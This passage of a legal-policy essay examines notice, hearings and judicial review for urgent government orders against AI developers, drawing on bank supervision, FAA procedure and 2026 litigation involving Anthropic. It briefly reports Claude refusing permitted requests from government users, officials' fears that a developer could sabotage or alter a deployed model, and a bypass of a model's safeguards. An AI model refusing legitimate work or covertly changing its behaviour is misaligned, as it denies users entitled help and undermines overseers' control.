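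It is also unclear how much secrecy contributed to the bank's failure. Large depositors and shareholders did not know about the many unresolved findings, so they could not ask why there were so many. If they had known, they might have pressed the managers to act, or caused the same run a year earlier. Congress could have received the information in confidence without that risk, and a regular count of overdue findings at large banks would have helped it decide where to ask questions.

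Outsiders learned about the FDIC's apparent overreach because a well-funded company went to court, and about the Federal Reserve's weak supervision because a bank collapsed. Confidentiality had hidden both kinds of mistake. An AI agency with the same confidentiality could block a harmless model or let a dangerous one through, and outsiders would find either mistake equally hard to discover.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

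Bank regulators have begun to change what examiners may demand, how banks may appeal, and whom banks may tell, but only some of these changes are final.

On 27 August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC issued a joint rule on what examiners may demand. It took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Examiners may now raise a matter requiring attention in two situations. One is an actual violation of banking law. The other is a practice that departs from generally accepted standards of prudence and either has already caused material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to harm the bank or the deposit insurance fund under foreseeable conditions. A finding of an unsafe or unsound practice, which can lead to a formal order, now requires that future harm be likely. Examiners may still make suggestions, but may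 not treat them as findings the bank must correct.

The OCC also published for the first time its internal manual on matters requiring attention, as Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) reports. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

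The rule would have made the pause letters harder to justify, because "speculative concerns about future harm" no longer support a finding. Its effect on a case like Silicon Valley Bank is more doubtful. The OCC and the FDIC maintain that an examiner applying the new test in 2022 could have foreseen a sharp rise in interest rates and acted on the bank's vulnerability to it. That may be true, but the bank's examiners had already made many findings. They lacked a timely way to make the bank respond, and the new test does not provide one. Tarullo also cites a Federal Reserve plan to cut its supervision staff by 30%.

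The FDIC has adopted a final rule that sends banks' appeals to three people who are not FDIC employees and who must include a former banker. The rule also lets banks appeal more of the findings that lead to enforcement cases, according to National Mortgage News' *FDIC adds banker to regulatory appeals board in final rule*. In February 2026, the OCC proposed a new appeals board that would decide each case afresh, along with stronger protection against retaliation, and sought comments for 60 days (OCC, 2026). Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Rule to Restructure Supervisory Appeals Process* reports that the agency acknowledged only about 1% of its institutions file appeals. A later guide on the CLS Blue Sky Blog still describes the plan as a proposal.

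The changes to confidentiality are proposals too. The FDIC published its version in June and extended the comment period to 5 October. In August, the OCC proposed letting banks share information without asking first in six situations, which Orrick's *OCC proposes to overhaul rules governing disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2026) describes. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) lists affiliates, service providers and merger partners as the main beneficiaries of both plans.

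A bank would therefore find it easier to do business, but it still could not tell its customers or the newspapers what its examiners had demanded. The FDIC's plan separately covers what banks may disclose from records more than 25 years old, which is close to Tahyar's idea. The reforms would give banks more protection from examiners, but the public would learn little more than it does now.

### An order that binds at once

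Bank regulators also have a formal emergency power. Under section 1818(c) of Title 12 of the U.S. Code, an agency may issue a temporary cease-and-desist order when it determines that a practice is likely to cause insolvency or a serious loss of assets, weaken the bank, or otherwise harm depositors before an ordinary proceeding could finish. The order binds the bank as soon as the agency serves it. The agency must also serve a notice of charges, which leads to a full hearing, and the bank has ten days to ask a federal district court to set aside, limit or suspend the order.

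Section 1818(u) requires the agency to publish its final orders. The agency may delay publication for a reasonable time only if it determines in writing that publication would seriously threaten a bank's safety and soundness. Congress made publication the default even though news can destroy a bank.

The June letter to Anthropic was just as fast but gave the company much less protection. Lutnick brought no charges that Anthropic could answer, no hearing was to follow, and the controls had no end date. Congress has also largely exempted export controls from the APA's provisions on judicial review, but gave banks an express right to go to court within days.

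The bank procedure has weaknesses. Hill found that courts have so little power over the agencies' orders that regulators almost always win, and that many banks do not bother to contest them. The procedure also protects a bank only when the agency chooses to use it. The FDIC could hardly have met the test for a temporary order to stop a crypto service that a bank had not yet launched, but it could pause the service by letter without showing that harm was likely. If Congress gave AI agencies a similar emergency power but left them free to make informal requests, they would be tempted to do the same whenever their evidence was weak.

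### How far the comparison holds

Secrecy protects a bank because news of its problems can itself harm the bank. If people learn that officials have found a fault in an AI model, the developer may lose customers and money, but the news does not make the model more dangerous in the same way. The harm that officials fear comes from people who know how to exploit the fault. That risk justifies hiding the technique for exploiting it, and sometimes the part of the model it affects. It is a much weaker reason to hide the directive's existence, its legal authority or the identity of the official who issued it.

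The need for secrecy also usually ends sooner for AI than for banks. Anthropic could describe the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards in general terms within three weeks, once it had a classifier that blocked the technique. A bank's weaknesses and the danger of a run may last for years. Weaknesses in encryption are the hard case for AI, because organisations need years to replace a widely used code and even a hint about where to look could help an attacker. Yet in December OpenAI and Anthropic announced, without naming the algorithms, that they had found such weaknesses, so disclosing that a problem exists need not reveal how to exploit it.

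AI agencies also have much less legal authority than bank supervisors. A bank accepts supervision along with its charter and deposit insurance, and Congress has given examiners access to its records and penalties that vary with the seriousness of a problem. AI developers have no charter, no supervision statute and no resident examiners. Government testers get access to their models through voluntary agreements, mostly around the time of a release. Menand's argument from the charter does not apply to them, because the government does not delegate a public function to a developer by letting it sell a chatbot.

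The nineteenth-century OCC is a closer match for the AI agencies of 2026. It could put a national bank into receivership for breaking the law, but had few other tools to use against one that was merely careless. Closing a bank was often too drastic, so examiners relied on the possibility of closure. The Commerce Department similarly had the power to take a model away from every customer, and officials could rely on the fear of that power when they made smaller requests. Congress reduced this problem for banks in 1966 and 1978 by creating intermediate penalties, which let regulators respond proportionately to moderate dangers.

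Tarullo's point about measurement also applies to AI models. Nobody can directly observe the chance that a model will help someone carry out a serious attack, so officials must rely on test scores, and a developer could pass the tests while its model remained dangerous. This is a good argument for letting experts look beyond the scores. But today's bank examiners work alongside detailed public rules that reflect a decision about how much risk society should accept. Frontier models have no such rules, so officials who hold back a model are making that decision themselves, as bank supervisors did in the 1960s.

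The OCC can publish a summary of an appeal without revealing which bank brought it, because it supervises many banks. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a reader could probably identify the developer from the date alone. AI agencies therefore could not rely on anonymity to protect confidentiality when they publish decisions. They would also have less need of it, since a developer named in a published decision would not face a run on its deposits.

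## Notice and a chance to answer

The banking statute gives a bank that receives a temporary cease-and-desist order ten days to challenge it in court. Congress has set no such timetable for directives about AI models, so a developer that wants a hearing must usually rely on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Judges first decide whether the government has taken something the amendment protects. If so, they consider what procedure the government owed and whether that procedure had to come before the directive or could follow it.

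### What a developer can lose

Nobody has a general constitutional right to make sales. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a person has a property interest in a benefit only if some law or agreement gives him a legitimate claim to it. In *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), it added that a company's assets, including its goodwill, are property, but the activity of doing business is not. A developer therefore has to point to something it already owns or is owed, such as the model itself or its contracts with paying customers.

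A developer can contest an order to withdraw a released model more easily than an order to delay a release, because a withdrawal stops it from performing existing contracts. With a delay, the developer mainly loses sales it hoped to make, although it can still argue that a ban on all use of the model makes valuable property worthless for a time.

Export controls give the government a further argument, because the Supreme Court held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Commerce Department lawyers could cite the case to defend an order like the June letter to Anthropic. It would help them less with customers inside the United States, whom the letter also cut off in practice.

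Damage to reputation requires notice and a hearing only when the person also loses a legal right, a combination lawyers call "stigma-plus". In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had circulated a man's photograph on a flyer of "active shoplifters", and the Court held that the damage to his name was not enough. But in *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), the Court required notice and a hearing because officials had publicly posted the names of people they considered excessive drinkers, and the law then barred others from selling them alcohol.

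A confidential directive fits that doctrine badly, because a label that nobody sees does little damage to a reputation. Officials who keep a directive secret therefore weaken one of the developer's grounds for demanding a hearing. Due process also applies only when the government takes something. A developer that agrees to delay a model has arguably given up the sales voluntarily, so OpenAI would have struggled to claim a right to a hearing over GPT-5.6 without first proving coercion.

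### The three factors in Mathews v. Eldridge

Once a company has shown a protected interest, courts decide how much procedure it was due by applying *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had been receiving federal disability benefits when a state agency concluded from medical reports that he had recovered. The agency told him its reasons and let him reply in writing, but the payments stopped before he could get a full hearing. The Supreme Court found this sufficient after weighing three factors:

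1. the private interest that the government's action affects
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how far additional safeguards would reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the cost and burden of those safeguards.

The second factor often decides the case. Eldridge lost partly because doctors' written reports usually settle whether someone can work, so an in-person hearing would have corrected few errors. An AI developer can often settle the disputed facts, such as whether a bypass works on the current version or whether other models can do the same, so asking the developer is likely to catch mistakes.

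The value of consulting the developer before an order takes effect depends on how long a mistaken order would otherwise last. Suppose a withdrawal costs a developer $10 million a day, one in five withdrawals is a mistake, and a few hours' discussion beforehand would catch half of the mistakes. If a mistaken order would otherwise last 18 days, the discussion saves $18 million on average. If a later hearing would end the mistaken order after five days, the discussion saves only $5 million. A 1 in 2,000 chance that the delay would allow an attack causing $10 billion in damage would cancel that $5 million saving.

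The figures are invented, and judges do not calculate this way. But the example shows why acting first is easier to justify when a prompt hearing follows, and why officials who offer no such hearing should have to show more before they skip prior notice.

### When the government may act first

The Supreme Court accepted an emergency exception in *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908). City inspectors demanded that a warehouse hand over 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten, so that they could destroy it. When the warehouse refused, officials blocked its deliveries. The company argued that there was no emergency, because the poultry would keep in cold storage for three months, which left time for a hearing. The Court ruled that the city could destroy unfit food without waiting. The owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to prove that the food had been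 unfit.

In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the Court extended the exception to a product that was not dangerous in itself. The FDA had seized shipments of a food supplement eleven times because it believed the accompanying booklet misled buyers. The seller wanted a hearing before the agency found probable cause for multiple seizures. The Court held that the later court case over the seized goods was enough, even though an official might abuse the power in the meantime.

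*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) explains more fully when an agency may act before holding a hearing. The FDIC suspended James Mallen, the president of a small Iowa bank, after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements to the agency. The statute entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of requesting one and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. The Court upheld this timetable because the government had an important interest in protecting depositors and the indictment gave "substantial assurance that the deprivation is not baseless or unwarranted". It also warned that an unjustified delay in the later hearing would at some point violate the Constitution.

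An official who shuts down an AI model has no grand jury to rely on. A dated report from a testing centre that reproduced the dangerous behaviour could play a similar role, because someone other than the official would have found evidence of a problem. A phone call from a competitor or investor would give much less assurance.

*Mallen* also shows that constitutional protections may come too late to help a developer much. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, and the process the Court approved for Mallen could take 90 days. A developer might establish its right to a later hearing and still find the model nearly out of date when the hearing ended.

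### Evidence the company has not seen

A hearing is of little use to a company that does not know what claims it must answer. The leading national security case on this is *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, decided by the D.C. Circuit appeals court in 2014. Ralls was an American company owned by two Chinese nationals. In 2012 it bought four companies developing wind farms in Oregon, near airspace used for Navy training. The Committee on Foreign Investment, a group of federal agencies that reviews such purchases, investigated the deal and restricted work at the sites. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

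Ralls had presented its case to the committee, but nobody had told it what evidence it was answering. The court held that Ralls had a property interest under state law in the companies it had bought. It rejected the government's argument that Ralls had forfeited any protection by completing the purchase without first seeking approval. Ralls was entitled to notice of the intended action, the unclassified evidence behind it, and a chance to rebut that evidence. It had no right to see classified material. The court did not decide whether the wind farms were a threat, and its ruling did not give them back to Ralls.

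*Ralls* would help a frontier developer in two ways. If no law requires approval, a developer that releases a model without it should keep its property rights in the model. And officials cannot withhold an entire file just because part of it is secret. But the case did not involve an emergency, since the government had taken months over its review.

### Anthropic's supply-chain cases

Two courts applied these principles to Anthropic in 2026 and reached opposite results on closely related facts. Both cases concern the company's status as a government supplier, and officials announced their action publicly, so neither involves a secret order to withdraw a model. They are still the best recent evidence of the procedure that judges expect when officials act quickly against an AI developer.

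American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main family of models, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked for permission to put Claude to "all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

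President Trump then posted an instruction for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In letters that Anthropic received on 4 March, he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. It could challenge the designation under section 3252 of Title 10 in a district court in California, but Congress had given the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over the one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

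#### The California rulings

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin blocked the three measures before her, including the section 3252 designation, until she could decide the case. She found that the government had probably denied Anthropic due process by damaging its reputation and shutting it out of government work without first giving it any meaningful notice or chance to answer.

Hegseth's ultimatum was not adequate notice. Anthropic knew from the ultimatum that the department disliked its contract terms, but learned only from the lawsuit why officials considered the company a security risk. Emil Michael, an under secretary, had written in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The company replied in court that it had no technical means of accessing a model the department was already using. If officials had asked in February, they could have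 had that answer before they acted.

Lin also found no evidence of urgency. The department had worked under the disputed terms for more than a year and planned to take six months to remove Claude. Secrecy could not explain the lack of notice either, because the government filed almost all its evidence publicly.

Lin's final ruling of 27 August went further. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she held that the government had violated due process. By then the government no longer claimed to have evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. It relied instead on the possibility that a future version would contain hidden faults. Lin replied that this danger was not urgent, because the department tests each new version and decides when to install it.

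Lin took the required procedure from two D.C. Circuit cases. One concerned an Iranian opposition group that the State Department had labelled a terrorist organisation, and the other, decided on 18 August, concerned Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Unless officials show a particular need for speed, they must notify the organisation, disclose the unclassified material they rely on, and let it reply at least in writing. The government argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or sue, but Lin held that this was too late unless the government had a strong reason for not giving notice and a chance to reply beforehand.

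Lin did not require prior notice in every case. Officials may act first if, for example, notice would let a suspected terrorist group move its money. She accepted that many section 3252 designations would be constitutional without prior process, because the danger is urgent, the target is a foreign company with no due process rights, or a hostile company does little federal business. She also held that the department had conceded violating section 3252's own procedures, and that these errors were not harmless.

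#### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The 2018 Act normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an agency head excludes a supplier. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 2026) describes an exception for when "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. The agency head may then delay notice temporarily, but must give it as soon as practicable after dealing with the urgent problem.

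In March, Anthropic asked the court to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, and the judges refused on 8 April. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judicial control over how the department obtained vital AI during an active military conflict. But they acknowledged that Anthropic had raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as urgent under the Act, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

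On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had satisfied due process because it had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair opportunity to contest them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the department sent a supplementary notice with its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider. The majority held that officials could hear from Anthropic after excluding it because they needed to move quickly.

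The majority considered any breach of the Act's own notice rule harmless because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" and could not show that an earlier challenge would have made a difference. The court therefore did not need to decide when an agency head may claim urgency under the Act, one of the questions it had called difficult in April. According to CCIA, Judge Karen Henderson dissented only over the meaning of "supply chain risk", not over the procedure.

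#### Why the courts disagreed

The courts differed partly because they reviewed different actions. Lin also reviewed the two social media announcements, which offered Anthropic no later process, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion that the department had reconsidered. The statutes also differ, since Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, while the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate one. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

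But the definitions do not explain the disagreement about due process, since Hegseth made both designations on the same day and the government defended both with Michael's memorandum. The courts also disagreed about how urgent the situation was. Katsas pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over a current operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin knew of a case in which Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but she regarded the refusals as a problem with the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had promptly worked to fix them.

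Lin judged the procedure by what Anthropic knew when officials acted, whereas the D.C. Circuit judged it in hindsight, after the company had received the evidence and lost.

Lin has the better argument on prior notice. A department that can take 180 days to remove a product can usually take two days to ask the supplier whether its fears are correct. The best reply is that officials had to stop relying on Claude for new work at once, even if removing it from old systems took longer. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, but it does not show that a short conversation first would have been dangerous.

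The D.C. Circuit's view of harmless error also gives agencies an incentive to skip required notice. An official can hear the company afterward, reject its answer, and then cite that rejection as proof that notice would have changed nothing. Hegseth, who had ended his February post with "This decision is final", also decided whether to reconsider. A chance to answer after the decision is a much better substitute for one beforehand when a different official reconsiders it.

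#### Where further review stands

Neither dispute is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. It argued, among other things, that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

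Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the administration had appealed Lin's March injunction. WIRED expected that appeals over both courts' rulings could take years. For now, Lin's judgment has set aside the designation under section 3252, but the exclusion under the 2018 Act remains in force.

### How the FAA grounds a pilot

Congress has already designed a fast procedure for aviation, another technical field where mistakes can kill people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke the certificates that pilots, airlines and aircraft need to fly. Normally the holder can answer the charges before the FAA acts, and an appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, puts the order on hold. In an emergency the order takes effect at once, and section 44709 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code sets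 short deadlines for the review that follows. The right-hand column shows how Congress could adapt those deadlines to AI.

| Step | FAA emergency order | Possible rule for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The FAA tells the holder the charges or other reasons before acting, even in an emergency | The agency names the model, the danger and its legal authority in the order |
| Immediate effect | The FAA advises the NTSB that there is an emergency and that safety requires immediate effect | The agency certifies the same to an independent reviewer |
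| Challenge to the emergency | The holder has 48 hours from receiving the order | 48 hours |
| Decision on the emergency | The NTSB has five days from the request | Five days |
| Decision on the whole case | The NTSB has 60 days from the FAA's notice of the emergency | 30 days, because developers replace models so quickly |

The procedure separates two decisions that officials made together in June: whether the danger is too urgent for the order to wait, and whether the order is right. If the NTSB finds no emergency, the order is suspended while the appeal continues, but the FAA can still win the case. A reviewer can therefore decide the urgency question quickly, without first resolving a difficult technical dispute.

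On this timetable, Anthropic would have had until the early evening of 14 June to challenge the emergency, and a decision would have been due by 19 June. A ruling in Anthropic's favour could have restored Fable 5 at least 11 days before the Commerce Department lifted its controls, and a ruling for the government would have given officials an independent finding to show their critics.

The aviation model fits AI imperfectly because pilots hold certificates that Congress protects, the NTSB has long experience with aviation, and FAA cases seldom depend on classified evidence. An AI reviewer would need cleared staff and access to testers from its first day. Five days is also a long time for a hospital that has lost an AI tool, or for officials who believe the reviewer is about to restore a dangerous one.

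### Four ways to notify and hear the company

The options below differ in whom they help and how much they slow the government down. Congress could combine them. It could also apply them to requests as well as orders, though the Constitution probably does not require that.

#### Prior notice measured in hours

A rule could require an agency to give a developer time to respond, for example six hours, before an order takes effect. The notice would describe the behaviour that worries officials in enough detail for engineers to reproduce it. In June, Anthropic reportedly got 90 minutes and no details, which would not have met this standard.

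The security objection is that someone could use the model for an attack during those hours, or copy information from it before access ends. A leak would make this more likely, because attackers would learn that they had little time left. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers can restrict the dangerous function within minutes, while it prepares its answer. Officials would send the notice to a few named people, and the developer normally gains nothing by helping anyone evade the directive, unlike a terrorist group that could empty its bank account if warned of a freeze. If officials have evidence that an attack is under way or that the developer will not cooperate, they should be able to skip this step by saying so in writing.

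#### Immediate action and a hearing within days

Under the second option, the model goes offline at once, and the developer can appear before an independent reviewer within a few days. This option best fits the Supreme Court's emergency cases, and the FAA's procedure is the obvious template for it.

Officials can object that a quick hearing would take their few experts away from the emergency. A reviewer with incomplete evidence might also put a dangerous model back online, and that mistake could be irreversible. A narrow early hearing would answer the first objection, because officials would have to present only the evidence they already had when they claimed an emergency. If they need a week to prepare it, they may not have had much evidence. The second objection is more serious, but Congress could address it by letting the reviewer partly restore the model until the full decision, for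 example only for existing business customers or with the disputed function switched off.

This option does not prevent the initial harm. If officials wrongly withdraw a model, its developer still loses several days of sales, and some customers may not come back.

#### Written reasons with an unclassified summary

Under the third option, which is closest to *Ralls*, the agency would give the developer a dated statement of its reasons and legal authority, attach the unclassified evidence, and summarize anything it had to leave out. The first two options would achieve little without this, because the developer would have to guess what to answer.

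Even a summary can reveal secrets. If officials write that a foreign service has found a weakness in a certain part of a model, a careful reader may work out how they know. However, the agency would give the summary only to the developer, which already has the model and often needs the technical details to repair it. Officials can usually describe what the model did without revealing who saw it.

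When almost all the evidence is secret, a summary of it may be too vague to answer. Employees or lawyers with security clearances could then read the evidence instead. Anthropic could probably have arranged this, since the Pentagon had given it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A smaller developer without such a clearance would need an independent, cleared advocate to read the file and argue on its behalf, but the advocate could not discuss the secret parts with the engineers who know the model best.

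#### Notice to affected customers

A model's customers have little constitutional claim to their own hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government withdrew a nursing home's right to federal payments, and many residents faced a move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no due process right to a hearing because the action affected them only indirectly. Any duty to notify customers would therefore have to come from Congress or the agency's own rules.

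Advance notice to thousands of customers would soon become public, and anyone planning to misuse the model would rush to do so before it went offline. This is a convincing objection to advance notice, but not to a message sent at the moment of withdrawal. Within minutes, the developer could tell customers which models have gone offline, on whose authority, when officials will next review the decision, and whom to contact, without describing the weakness.

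Some customers also need a way to reply. A hospital or a company defending its network during an attack might face more danger from losing the model than from keeping it. An agency could let such users apply for temporary, closely monitored access within a day. The Pentagon made a similar allowance for itself, with up to 180 days to stop using Claude. Fable 5's customers, however, lost the model within five hours of a letter they had not seen.

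## Review by courts and independent bodies

One of those customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June 2026, eleven days after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. Legion is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), its platform relied on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. It dropped the suit when access to the models returned, so no judge decided whether the directive was lawful. Legion would have had to overcome several legal barriers to get that decision.

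### Final agency action

Under the APA, courts usually review only final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it is a finished decision with legal consequences. In that case, the Fish and Wildlife Service had advised another agency to keep more water in two reservoirs to protect endangered fish. The advice was not formally binding, but following it protected the agency from penalties for harming the fish, and ignoring it carried a serious legal risk. The Supreme Court held that the advice was final agency action.

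In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Environmental Protection Agency had ordered an Idaho couple to restore a building plot that it considered a protected wetland. The agency refused them a hearing, and they could face penalties of up to $75,000 for each day they disobeyed. The agency argued that they should wait until it took them to court. The Supreme Court unanimously let them sue first, and held that the agency's offer to discuss the order informally did not make the order less final. *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016) applied the same reasoning to a written finding that land where a company wanted to mine peat contained federally protected waters. The finding did not require the company to do anything, but a finding that the land contained no such waters would have protected the company from civil suits by the government for five years.

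The June letter would easily have passed this test. It said Anthropic needed a licence immediately, and exporting without a required licence can be a crime. Lutnick's power to change his mind later makes no difference, since agencies can revise most of their decisions.

Requests usually fail the finality test. The FDA had warned makers of ear candles that they were breaking the law and that it might seize their products. In *Holistic Candlers v. FDA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit held that the warnings were not final, because the FDA had not yet decided to act and the letters had no legal effect of their own. A court would be even less likely to review a private request that OpenAI start with a few partners. Under *Hawkes*, however, a developer might be able to challenge a refusal to clear its model if officials had bound themselves in writing not to act against any model they cleared, because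 the refusal would then have a legal consequence. Officials can avoid that risk by relying on informal understandings instead of written commitments.

### What the export statute leaves open

Courts cannot give ordinary review even to final decisions that the Commerce Department makes under the Export Control Reform Act, because section 4821 (*Administrative procedure* in the U.S. Code) exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). A judge therefore cannot apply the usual APA test of whether the department considered the evidence and rationally explained its choice.

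The exceptions concern penalties. Anthropic could have demanded a formal hearing if it had ignored the letter and the department had tried to fine it, but it obeyed and so had no such right. In *Sackett*, the Supreme Court refused to make people disobey an order before they could challenge it, but the export statute puts companies in much the same position. An individual who wilfully violates export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years.

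Congress had put a similar exemption in the 1979 export statute, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000). The National Academies noted that the 1979 Act was the only major export-control statute to exempt the department's actions from APA review. The exemption makes sense for much of the department's ordinary work. Officials who block a shipment of machine tools are often judging a foreign government's intentions from intelligence reports, and a long lawsuit could reveal what they know. The exemption is harder to justify for an order that in practice took a product away from American customers.

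Two kinds of claim can still be brought despite the exemption, and the first is constitutional. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA dismissed an employee after he told the agency he was gay. The Supreme Court held that he could not challenge the dismissal under the APA, but let his constitutional claims continue because Congress had not clearly ruled them out. A developer that receives an export order can therefore still argue that officials denied it due process or punished it for speech.

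The second is that officials acted beyond the powers Congress gave them. Courts hear this claim even under the export statute, but the challenger must usually show that officials violated a clear and specific statutory command. In *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce* (2022), the delivery company objected that the department could penalise it for unknowingly carrying illegal exports. The D.C. Circuit considered and rejected the claim. A Chinese textile company, Changji Esquel, lost a similar case that year over its place on a trade blacklist. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court described such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football.

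MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion alleged the government had exceeded the export statute, the main sanctions statute and the APA. The exemption would probably have defeated the APA claim. Legion may well have been right that using a model online is not an export, but that argument depends on a disputed definition, and officials do not clearly violate a statute by taking one side of a reasonable dispute. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Legion also argued that the models and their answers were "informational materials". However, the explicit protection for such materials is in the sanctions statute, which Lutnick had not cited.

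The skipped process for identifying emerging technologies would have been a stronger argument, though only against one of Lutnick's two grounds.

### Whether a customer has standing

To have standing, a plaintiff needs an injury that the defendant caused and that a court could probably remedy. Legion's injury was clear. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* reports that Legion told the court it had lost its engineers' main tool and that each further day eroded its ability to survive.

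Causation was less straightforward because Anthropic, not the government, had switched off the models. The order directly covered Legion's Canadian developers, but its American staff lost access only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. *Bennett* also supports Legion on this point, because it attributes an injury to the government when officials effectively force someone else to inflict it. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court went further and let fuel producers challenge the approval of California's car emissions rules, which applied only to carmakers but would predictably reduce fuel sales. Anthropic's public objections to the order also suggest that it would have restored access if Legion had won. Legion therefore probably had standing.

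A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 in June would have had a much weaker case, because they would have faced the same problem of proof that defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy*.

Foreign customers have another disadvantage, because the Supreme Court held in a 2020 case about foreign aid groups that foreign citizens and organisations outside the United States have no rights under the US Constitution. A hospital in France could at most have argued that Lutnick exceeded his statutory powers. The same limit would have applied to Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models when it lost access.

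### What happens when officials lift the directive

Federal courts normally dismiss a case as moot once there is nothing left for them to stop. The Commerce Department lifted its controls a week after Legion sued, and access began returning on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A government cannot always end a lawsuit by withdrawing the measure being challenged. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), an American citizen sued over his placement on the No Fly List and alleged that FBI agents had offered to remove him if he became an informant. The government took him off the list during the case and declared that it would not relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not make the case moot, because the government had not shown that it would not list him again for the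 same reasons.

Legion could have made a similar argument. Lutnick did not promise never to reimpose the controls and gave no public explanation that would have ruled it out. Courts may also hear a dispute that ends too quickly to be litigated if the same plaintiff can reasonably expect to face it again. The government's best reply would have been that Anthropic had fixed the flaw, so any future order would rest on different facts. That reply might have defeated a claim about the evidence for this order, but it would have been less persuasive against the claim that the department has no power over online access to any model.

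Legion had little reason to test these arguments once its engineers had their tool back. It would probably have won only a declaration about the law, with no compensation for the lost days. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case "was never just about Legion", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. She argued that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat, but Legion would have had to pay for the litigation to get the ruling those companies needed.

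### Why the target may not sue

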